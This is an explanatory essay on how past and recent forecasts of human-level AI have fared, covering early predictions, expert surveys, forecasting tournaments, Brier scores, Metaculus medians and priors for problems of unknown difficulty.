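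The most extreme quotation is also the least reliable. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied it at once, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation made up. Darrach got many other things wrong, including Alan Turing's first name. He also claimed that a Stanford robot could explore the Moon alone for months, but it could barely travel down a straight corridor. It seems best to leave this forecast out of the record. Minsky's own account of his views in 1970, that AI might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, isn't well documented either. The earliest source Muehlhauser found for it dates from 1981.

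### Two surveys, forty years apart

Surveys give a fairer picture than quotations because they can include sceptics who would never bother to publish a forecast. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported the earliest known survey on human-level AI, in which 67 British and American computer scientists estimated in 1972 how long it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence. In Muehlhauser's version of the results, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years and 42% chose more than 50.

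(Another version is in circulation. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint the poll with figures labelled as percentages that add up to only 62. They are probably head counts, and if so they give nearly the same shares.)

The median answer was 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that this was further away than the median in almost every later survey. When she wrote, almost three-quarters of the answers could still have turned out to be right. The 50 years ended in 2022, so now only the 42% who chose more than 50 years could still be right.

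The respondents did not give probabilities, and they had only five options, so someone who thought 35 years might have rounded up to 50. But if we treat the shares as a rough pooled probability, the group's forecast was respectable. It gave a bit under 60% to human-level AI arriving by 2022 and about 42% to the actual outcome, which was that it did not.

The Müller and Bostrom survey of 2012–13 set a lower bar than the AI Impacts surveys do. It defined HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. These medians exclude respondents who ticked "never", as about one in six did for the 90% date.

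The 2040 date can't be checked yet. HLMI had not arrived by 2022, but the typical respondent had thought it 90% likely that it wouldn't, so this counts only very slightly in the group's favour.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: machines can do any work a man can do | 1960 | 1980 | Failed |
| Good: machines set off an explosion in science | 1962 | 1978 | Failed |
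| Minsky: AI "substantially solved" within a generation | 1967 | About 1997 | Failed |
| Good: a machine far cleverer than any person | 1970 | 1984–2004 | Failed |
| 1972 poll: 20 years or less (27% of answers) | 1972 | 1992 | Failed |
| 1972 poll: 20 to 50 years (32%) | 1972 | 2022 | Failed |
| 1972 poll: more than 50 years (42%) | 1972 | After 2022 | Open |
| Müller and Bostrom: 50% chance of HLMI | 2012–13 | 2040 | Open |

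### How widespread the early optimism was

Muehlhauser concluded that the early hype was real but that people often exaggerate it. He puts its peak between 1956 and 1973. Some of the field's founders thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades, partly because they saw chess as the core of human thought and expected a program that mastered it to have mastered much else.

But their colleagues often disagreed. Claude Shannon, who had co-written the Dartmouth proposal, suggested in 1961 that tasks like translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer that would be very difficult to invent. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a public discussion in 1961, John Pierce of Bell Labs told McCarthy and Minsky that their arguments for optimism had not converted him at all. In 1965 the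 philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of the methods of the day, which Muehlhauser considers largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. Most early papers on AI give no dates, and people who expected slow progress had little reason to write down a forecast.

The optimism then faded quickly. The collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. AI boomed again in the early 1980s, but he thinks this boom was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn one another about inflated expectations.

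Muehlhauser also tried to work out what he would have believed in the 1960s. He guessed that he might well have sided with Simon and Minsky after fewer than 15 hours of reading, but would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits that he can't know this, because he already knows how things turned out. His guess still suggests that people who looked for good reasons to doubt could have found them at the time.

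### A collection of 95 predictions, and the mistake in it

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to assess AI predictions using data rather than anecdotes. Two researchers for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

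Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or only for superintelligence, he used it unchanged. He had to guess when the wording was ambiguous. For example, "within thirty years" could mean a deadline 30 years away or a range with its midpoint 15 years away.

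Experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Of 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) lay 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and that both groups favoured dates 15 to 25 years away. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

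The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and the journalist Darrach counted as an expert. Five people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what the data meant.

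Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the predictor's actual field.

| Predictor | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The numbers in each group are small, but the groups no longer look alike. The clustering remains strongest among AGI researchers and futurists. Among other AI researchers, barely a quarter of predictions fall in the window, too few to call the pattern a law.

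AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey summaries and entries that were not about general AI, leaving the 65 predictions described in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The median predicted date under Armstrong's coding stayed at 2030. Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead, but the six oldest, all made before 1980, were unusually optimistic. All six predicted a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

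In the cleaned data, people who answered surveys gave dates for human-level AI that were roughly ten years later than those from similar people who volunteered predictions. The groups are only roughly matched, but the direction of the difference makes sense, because people who expect a startlingly early date are more eager to announce it.

### "Always twenty years away"

The saying that AGI is always twenty years away poorly describes what the field as a whole has believed. Good guessed about 20 years in 1959, and Simon said much the same, but the typical answer in 1972 was 50 years. At a 2006 anniversary conference at Dartmouth, 123 people voted on the earliest date by which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In the results, which Müller and Bostrom published, 41% chose more than 50 years, 41% chose never, and only 7% chose 25 years or less. The saying fits volunteered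 predictions better, since about a third of those in Armstrong's sample put AGI roughly twenty years away.

Even a forecaster who had said "twenty years" every year since 1956 would not have contradicted herself. If she thought that AGI, as long as it hadn't yet appeared, had about a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, her median wait would always be 20 years.

Her problem is that it has failed to appear for so long. On her view there is a one-in-two chance of getting through any given 20 years without AGI. The chance of getting through the 70 years from 1956 to 2026 is therefore

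2^(−70/20) ≈ 9%.

That is unlikely, but less likely things happen often, so it is more useful to compare the forecast with alternatives. Someone with a constant 100-year median would have given the same 70 years a probability of 2^(−70/100), about 62%. The long wait is seven times as probable on that view, so anyone undecided between the two should shift substantially towards the slower one. If the first forecaster had always been 90% sure of AGI within the next 20 years, the probability of 70 years without it would be only about 0.03%, which would nearly refute that view.

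All of this wrongly assumes that 1956 was as good a year for building AGI as 2026. Laboratories now have vastly more money and computing power, so one can accept that the yearly chance was well below 3.4% for most of the period and still think it is that high today. Davidson's model is designed to account for this change by counting researchers and computing power as well as calendar years.

### Can anyone score forecasts this long?

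In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be on any subject. He looked for studies that had checked large collections of such forecasts, and he commissioned a new one. His main finding was that he could learn very little from any of these studies.

Vague wording is one reason long-range forecasts are hard to score. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to mark right or wrong, but a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is not, because a program might do well on IQ tests and be useless at everything else. Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, so we can't tell whether they were well calibrated. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if she claimed 50% confidence but badly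 overconfident if she claimed 90%.

Even a good score may mean little if the questions were easy. It helps to compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as extending the previous trend, but the old studies seldom made this possible. Most of the forecasters also didn't expect anyone to check their answers.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting studies avoid most of these faults, but they mainly cover shorter periods. Most questions in his Good Judgment Project ran for one to six months. In his earlier study of political experts, the "long-term" results published in 2005 usually covered three to five years. Accuracy fell towards chance over that time, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected from how people talk about the study. Tetlock and colleagues published further results on the longer forecasts in 2023.

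The AI forecasts are mostly unusable by these standards. Simon attached no probability to his, and readers still argue about what he meant. Good's forecast is more usable, because he gave ranges and said in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" was more likely than not before 2000. Müller and Bostrom collected probabilities, but conceded that they should perhaps have explained what "most professions" meant.

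### What the failures count against

Until AGI exists, every forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed will have failed, however good the forecaster. Someone who correctly expects AGI in 2035, for example, has had no chance to be proved right. Armstrong and Sotala's 15 failures therefore don't give a failure rate. The median date of their 95 predictions is 2030, so at least half are still open.

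The failed forecasts aren't independent either. Simon, Minsky and Good all forecast the same event, and it did not happen in the twentieth century. If we added another dozen people who made the same mistake at the same time, we would learn more about how popular the view was than about when AGI will come.

Selection may also have skewed the record. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies two likely biases towards early dates: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. The people who assembled the MIRI collection may have added another bias. Muehlhauser found that 46 of its 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and one blogger's series of interviews. People from a different circle might have collected predictions with quite different dates. AI Impacts still guesses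 that AI predictions are fairly informative, though less reliable than many other kinds of prediction.

The old failures do count heavily against inferring that human-level AI is near because a program can do something that takes intelligence in a person, such as playing chess. The early optimists reasoned this way, and in 1982 *Fortune* magazine called it the "first-step fallacy". Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded more broadly from the case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that experts tend to be overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement. Someone who expects AGI soon because a new system has passed a hard exam is reasoning much as Simon's generation did. A forecast based on progress measured over several years, on many kinds of work, has better support, and the failures of the 1960s count less against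 it.

A reader can put this into numbers by weighting a forecast by her trust in the method behind it. Suppose the method gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030, and she would otherwise say 5%. If she thinks the method has an even chance of being sound, her own estimate is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 5%, or about 33%. If the history of similar methods lowers her trust to 25%, her estimate falls to 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 19%. At that level of trust, the result depends a good deal on her starting figure. Starting from 15% instead of 5% would give her about 26%, and she can't determine which starting figure to use from the old forecasts.

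## Checking the record of recent forecasts of AI progress

The founders of AI seldom attached probabilities to their forecasts, so their record is little help in judging how far to trust forecasters today. Since 2015, forecasters have given probabilities and dates for particular tests, tasks and products, and enough of those dates have passed to check how accurate the forecasts were.

### Calibration and the Brier score

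A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage she uses. Calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts useful, because she could achieve it by giving every event the same probability, equal to the overall rate at which the events happen.

The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for telling likely events from unlikely ones. Take each probability *p*, subtract *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares:

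*B* = (1/*n*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)².

Zero is perfect. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33.

Suppose three people forecast the same ten AI milestones, and three of the ten happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% for all ten | 3 of the 10 happened | 0.21 |
| Ben | 70% for four, 10% for six | 3 of the 4, none of the 6 | 0.08 |
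| Carla | 95% for five, 5% for five | 3 of the 5, none of the other 5 | 0.18 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which milestones are close. Carla is badly overconfident, since only 60% of the milestones she was nearly sure of were reached. She still scores better than Ana because she picked out the right half of the list. So it helps to look at calibration and the score separately.

### Task dates in the AI Impacts surveys

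In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers how many years it would take for each of 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the answers six and a half years later. The researchers had the overall pace about right. He judged that AI had achieved ten of the tasks, and the forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have raised the score to 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have raised it to 0.29.

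A score of 0.21 only matches what anyone would have scored by giving every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks that had happened (10 of 32). Nobody knew that share in 2016, though, and giving every task a 10% chance would have scored 0.26. The researchers did have some sense of which tasks would be achieved first, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their dates among the tasks at random. His method also counted against them by recording any chance between 10% and 49% as 10%. Of the 32 forecasts, 24 were recorded as 10%, and six of those 24 tasks had happened, which is reasonable for forecasts that were mostly above 10%.

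The grades depend on judgement. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, another copy of the same analysis, notes that the score was 0.19 until Levermore changed his mind about two tasks. He marked AI as still unable to outplay professional testers on all Atari games, but *Atari early* had argued that a well-funded laboratory could probably already do it, years before the median date of 2026.

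Alexander graded the same 2016 forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* and was just as impressed. Six tasks had come later than the median date and six earlier. The only result outside the researchers' 90% range was that AI still couldn't beat the best people at the video game *Angry Birds*. He then graded the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions, and found its forecasts far worse. Nine tasks had come early and none late. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, could do five tasks that respondents had put four to ten years away. They also expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though it had reached that standard in 2019.

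Part of that contrast comes from when Alexander did the grading. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so in 2023 a task could be early but not yet late. A fairer test is to count the tasks that AI achieved by a date to which respondents had given less than a 10% chance. Eight of the nine tasks meet that description, but if the forecasts had been well calibrated, at most about three of the 32 should have. Eight is too many, but the mistakes weren't independent, because one system accounts for most of the tasks that AI hadn't already achieved.

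Alexander thinks respondents mainly choose a wait that sounds sensible. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the typical task moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to a fixed date, and it would have moved six years if they had always given the same wait. People who always put medium-hard tasks five to ten years away will look far-sighted or foolish depending on when they answer, so the 2016 group may simply have been lucky in their timing.

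Respondents seem to have been slow to adjust in the next round. Grace and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023 the forecast dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The 2023 respondents gave AI at least even odds of being able by 2028 to build a payment-processing website from scratch, fine-tune a language model unaided and fake a new song by a famous artist. It is still a little early to judge those forecasts.

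### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 of them experts in a relevant field and 80 superforecasters. They made forecasts on 172 questions, argued with one another and revised their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve.

Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests. Three were about MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

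| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Answering 50% each time would have given 0.25. All four results depended on how fast language models would improve, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

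Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts, so their general approach wasn't bad. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. For example, the superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Expecting little to change works well for most questions of this kind, and individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. On AI tests the two rules gave very different answers, and the superforecasters seem to have leaned towards the no-change rule, which was wrong.

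The median of everyone's forecasts did better than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat the trend line.

### Forecasts for a single year

Forecasters who had more experience in AI and looked only one year ahead did better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people took a survey about the coming year. It was run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most respondents had some experience in the field, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened.

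| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55–72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |
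| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

(Where there are two starting scores, the higher one includes OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared around the time of the survey.)

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high, so they show no clear systematic bias. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gives the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, no better than guessing. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give non-experts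 much practical help in making biological or similar weapons.

Early results from the Forecasting Research Institute's newer LEAP panel show more underestimation. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming-contest problems, the panel expected a best score of about 14%, and AI reached 33%. The two figures may not be based on exactly the same problems, so the size of the miss is uncertain. In a better documented case, the institute's spring 2026 survey, it asked how long a software task, in human working time, AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

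### Two detailed forecasts

Surveys collect quick answers. Some forecasters instead write down how they expect events to unfold, which gives critics more to check.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate coding and then AI research, with the crucial events in 2027. The project later graded its own predictions and found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In a later grading, the figure was about 75%. At those rates, an event that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take about 37 or 32 months.

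AI 2027 overestimated the pace of progress, although it came closer than most of the surveys of 2022. But a Brier score requires a probability, so nobody can compute one from a predicted pace. Its authors have said that they considered AGI in 2027 plausible, and roughly the most likely single year, but were not confidently predicting it. Even the most likely year may have only a modest chance. If AGI arrives in 2029, the scenario will have been wrong about the date but right about most of what a reader wanted to know. Some sympathetic readers still complained that the year in the title made it sound like a firm prediction.

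Critics have been harsher on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. She started from the computing power of the human brain, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI of that size, and asked when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. Her training estimates, or "biological anchors", ranged from the computation in one human lifetime to all the computation in the evolution of life. She weighted them by plausibility and reached a median of 2052 for transformative AI, which roughly means AI that can do everything people can.

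Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, rejected Cotra's whole method. He thought its premises were plainly false and that nobody knew the date. When pressed, he said her timelines were too long. Other critics have found it absurd to infer what a neural network requires from the genome or from evolution. Cotra's defenders reply that Yudkowsky made implicit forecasts too, including a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan on whether the world will end by 2030. They say that if AI that dangerous arrives only in the late 2030s or later, his forecasts will have been less accurate than hers.

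Six years without AGI since 2020 have not settled the disagreement over timelines. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, a 2020 forecast with a median of 2052 implies an 88% chance (2^(−6/32)) of no AGI in the first six years, and one with a median of 2030 implies a 66% chance (2^(−6/10)). The evidence therefore favours the later median by a ratio of only 1.3 to 1.

Cotra's own revision counts against her first estimate. In 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI earlier, to 2040. Alexander sorts her reasons into three roughly similar parts: language models had impressed her more than she expected, she had lowered the bar for transformative AI, and she had corrected inputs such as the price of computing, which she had set too high. Only the first and third concern errors in the forecast, but they suggest that the 2020 model predicted too late a date, whatever one thinks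 of its premises.

### Dated claims by prominent people

Famous predictions are easier to remember than survey medians, but they have a worse record. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracked eleven of them as of September 2026. Five had come due, and only one of those had come true, Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. However, the site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme, so one in five is not the success rate of AI experts in general.

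The best-known failure also shows how much the verdict depends on the grading. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks him wrong because the number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 to 36,024, about 17%, and a shortage persists. That is good evidence against his advice but weaker evidence about his forecast, which concerned how well machines could read scans. Even if software beats a hospital's radiologists on some images, the hospital may still need them for the rest of the job.

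Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The site counts that as missed, but he did not say whose code he meant, and the share could be far higher at an AI company than in the world as a whole. The site also counts as missed two claims about 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. Altman, who runs OpenAI, had written only that this might happen, so it is hard to say what would have proved him wrong.

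People have repeatedly predicted self-driving cars too early. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but in 2020 it had none in service. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 were much more cautious. According to the summary of their answers on Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI, they expected AI to outperform people at driving trucks by 2027, which is a year away.

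### Are the tests underestimated and the effects overestimated?

These results seem to show that AI does better on tests than people expect but changes the world less than they expect. Epoch AI cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's version of this idea, that models become impressive as quickly as optimists predict but become useful at the slower pace sceptics predict.

Different people made the two kinds of mistake. Cautious groups, such as the superforecasters of 2022, made the forecasts for tests that were too low, while company leaders and famous researchers made most of the inflated forecasts about jobs. If we had asked superforecasters in 2016 whether radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, they would probably have said no and been right.

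The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because the same people answered both kinds of question. Their benchmark forecasts were about right overall. They overestimated public concern about AI but underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half, partly because they started from an outdated figure. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was running at about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion, but it grew nearly fivefold.

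Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's effect on the economy, since a customer can pay for a tool that turns out to save little work. But the revenue figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that people always expect too much from AI outside the laboratory. LEAP's panel has also raised its expectations of AI's effects. In summer 2025, the most common view among superforecasters was that AI's impact in 2040 would most likely be that of a "technology of the decade". By spring 2026, the most common view was that it would most likely be that of a technology of the century, such as electricity.

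There are exceptions among forecasts of test results too. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, and the AI Digest group overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Levermore found that text generation and coding had progressed faster than respondents to the 2016 survey expected, while game-playing and robotics had progressed more slowly.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim that, since 2022, people without a strong prior interest in fast AI progress have underestimated how quickly language models would improve on well-defined problems in text, code and mathematics. Forecasts for physical tasks have mostly overestimated progress. Too few economic forecasts have been properly scored to support any rule, and halving them all on the assumption that economic effects always disappoint would have given poor estimates of revenue in 2025.

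### How the Metaculus dates have moved

Metaculus users revise their forecasts continuously, so their record shows how forecasters react to news. According to Alexander's history of the "weakly general" AI question, the median forecast was 2055 in early 2020. It fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 that year, then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason. It fell sharply again in April 2022, when Google's PaLM model showed that more computing power was still bringing the expected gains. The median hardly changed after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

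By July 2023 the median was January 2026, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). The article's original version in The Decoder gives October 2031 for the harder question on "general" AI. The table adds later readings from Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and from Longterm Wiki's copies of the harder question. The last row comes from Metaculus's list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026.

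| Date of reading | Median for "weakly general" AI | Median for "general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

For three years, forecasters have put the easier milestone about two years away. Over the same period, AI won Olympiad gold, and the best FrontierMath score rose from about 24% to over 40% in 2025 alone. It looks as if forecasters became more pessimistic while the evidence supported more optimism.

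The median of a forecast moves later as time passes without the event happening. In July 2025 Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of a qualifying system by 28 December 2025, 50% by 2 May 2027 and 75% by 9 May 2030. If we assume a constant yearly chance between each date and the next, someone who held that forecast and learned only that no such system had appeared by late July 2026 should have moved their median to about May 2029. The actual median was August 2028. Other news that year therefore seems to have brought the median forward by about nine months, even though the published date moved later.

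The question also requires that a single system pass all four of its tests and that somebody check. AI could become much more capable without anyone running all four tests on one system.

Individuals' forecasts moved in much the same way. The forecasting company FutureSearch found that between 2025 and 2026 Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the two main modellers at the AI Futures Project all moved their AGI dates later. But everyone it tracked who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Someone who quotes only one of those periods can therefore make the trend appear to go in either direction.

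### Whether skill on tests carries over to AGI

There is little evidence for adopting the AGI dates of the people with the best record on one-year questions. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and people's views on long-term risks were all close to zero. Those views include the risk from AI, but they are not AGI dates.

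The AI Digest survey bears more directly on whether people with shorter or longer timelines forecast better. Epoch AI split the respondents into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group forecast faster progress on benchmarks, but the two groups were about equally accurate, and the later group's very slight lead could easily be chance. Some people with good reputations did do well, with Cotra third out of 421 and Wildeford fourteenth, but the results don't favor either group's timelines.

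People can agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland had a median of about 2031 for AGI in early 2025, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it is several decades away. Epoch AI says that a crucial difference between them is how far they think benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. If both expect the same score next year, we can't use that score to judge which of them is right about AGI, however accurately they forecast it.

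The tournament's two groups did disagree about the tests. They also disagreed about a question that resolves in 2030, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave it 1% and experts 9%. A reader who began by trusting both equally would have said 5%. On average, the experts had given the four AI results 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 to 1. It would be wrong to multiply four such ratios together, because the results share a cause. Using the ratio once raises the reader's trust in the experts from 50% to 72%, and her estimate becomes

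0.72 × 9% + 0.28 × 1% ≈ 6.8%.

That is a modest change for such a large forecasting failure. It may still be too large, since it assumes that a group that better forecast results on school mathematics tests is also better at forecasting AGI. It may also be too small, because reweighting two old forecasts cannot produce an estimate above 9%, and both groups were so surprised by the test results that they may have needed to rethink their AGI forecasts from the beginning.

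## Setting a starting probability when the difficulty is unknown

Skill at forecasting benchmark scores doesn't establish a starting probability for AGI. For many events, a forecaster can count past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. But people only need to invent AGI once, and nobody knows whether it will take twice the effort spent so far or a million times as much. Simple models can still provide estimates, which range from under 1% to nearly 50% for AGI by the end of 2030, depending mostly on what one counts as effort.

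### A threshold that nobody can locate

The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* describes a problem by a single number, its difficulty *D*, which is the amount of effort needed to solve it. Any less effort leaves the problem completely unsolved. Effort can mean money, researcher-years or computing power. Building an economical fusion reactor and settling the Goldbach conjecture are problems of unknown difficulty. Giving every child a laptop would be hard, but it isn't a problem of this kind because we could estimate the cost fairly well.

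Here, not knowing *D* "to a factor of ten" means giving at most a 30% chance that *D* lies between *X* and 10*X*, whatever the amount *X*. (The 30% is adjustable.) Someone this uncertain will have a wide, smooth curve of belief when difficulty is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each step to the right multiplies the effort by ten.

The model replaces this curve with a flat box. Let *x* be the least effort that could plausibly be enough, and *y* the most that could plausibly be necessary. A log-uniform prior gives every factor of ten between them the same probability. The chance of success by effort *z* is then the share of the box to the left of *z*:

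P(*D* ≤ *z*) = log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*).

Suppose a problem could take anything from 1,000 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, with each of the three factors of ten in that range equally likely. The first 10,000 researcher-years then have a one-in-three chance of solving it. Each doubling of the total adds about 10 percentage points, since log 2 / log 1,000 ≈ 0.10. But doubling from 100,000 takes 100 times as much extra work as doubling from 1,000, so each extra researcher-year adds less to the probability than the one before.

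If researchers have already spent *z* and failed, they know that *D* is greater than *z*. They can cut off the part of the box to the left of *z* and scale up the rest until it adds to 100%. The chance of success by a later total *z*′ becomes

log(*z*′/*z*) / log(*y*/*z*).

In the example, after 10,000 researcher-years of failure, two factors of ten remain before *y*, and the next doubling of effort has a 15% chance of success. After 100,000, only one factor remains, and the chance rises to 30%. This rise seems perverse, but it follows from assuming that *y* is correct. If a million researcher-years will certainly be enough, each failure leaves less work in which success must come. If the researchers instead raise *y* tenfold after each failed factor of ten, three factors always remain and the next doubling always has a 10% chance.

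A Pareto distribution has this property of a constant chance per doubling. It suits someone with no idea of the scale of the problem, whose beliefs should look the same whether she measures effort in days or in centuries. After *z* units without success, it gives

P(*D* > *z*′ | *D* > *z*) = (*z*/*z*′)^α.

The chance that the next unit succeeds is α/*z*, where α is larger for problems one expects to be easier. Each doubling has a 50% chance of success if α is 1 and a 21% chance if α is 1/3. In the box model, the chance for the next unit is 1/(*z* ln(*y*/*z*)), which also contains the factor 1/*z*. The reader has to supply either an upper limit or a value of α, and the Global Priorities Project suggests that people may find an upper limit easier to judge.

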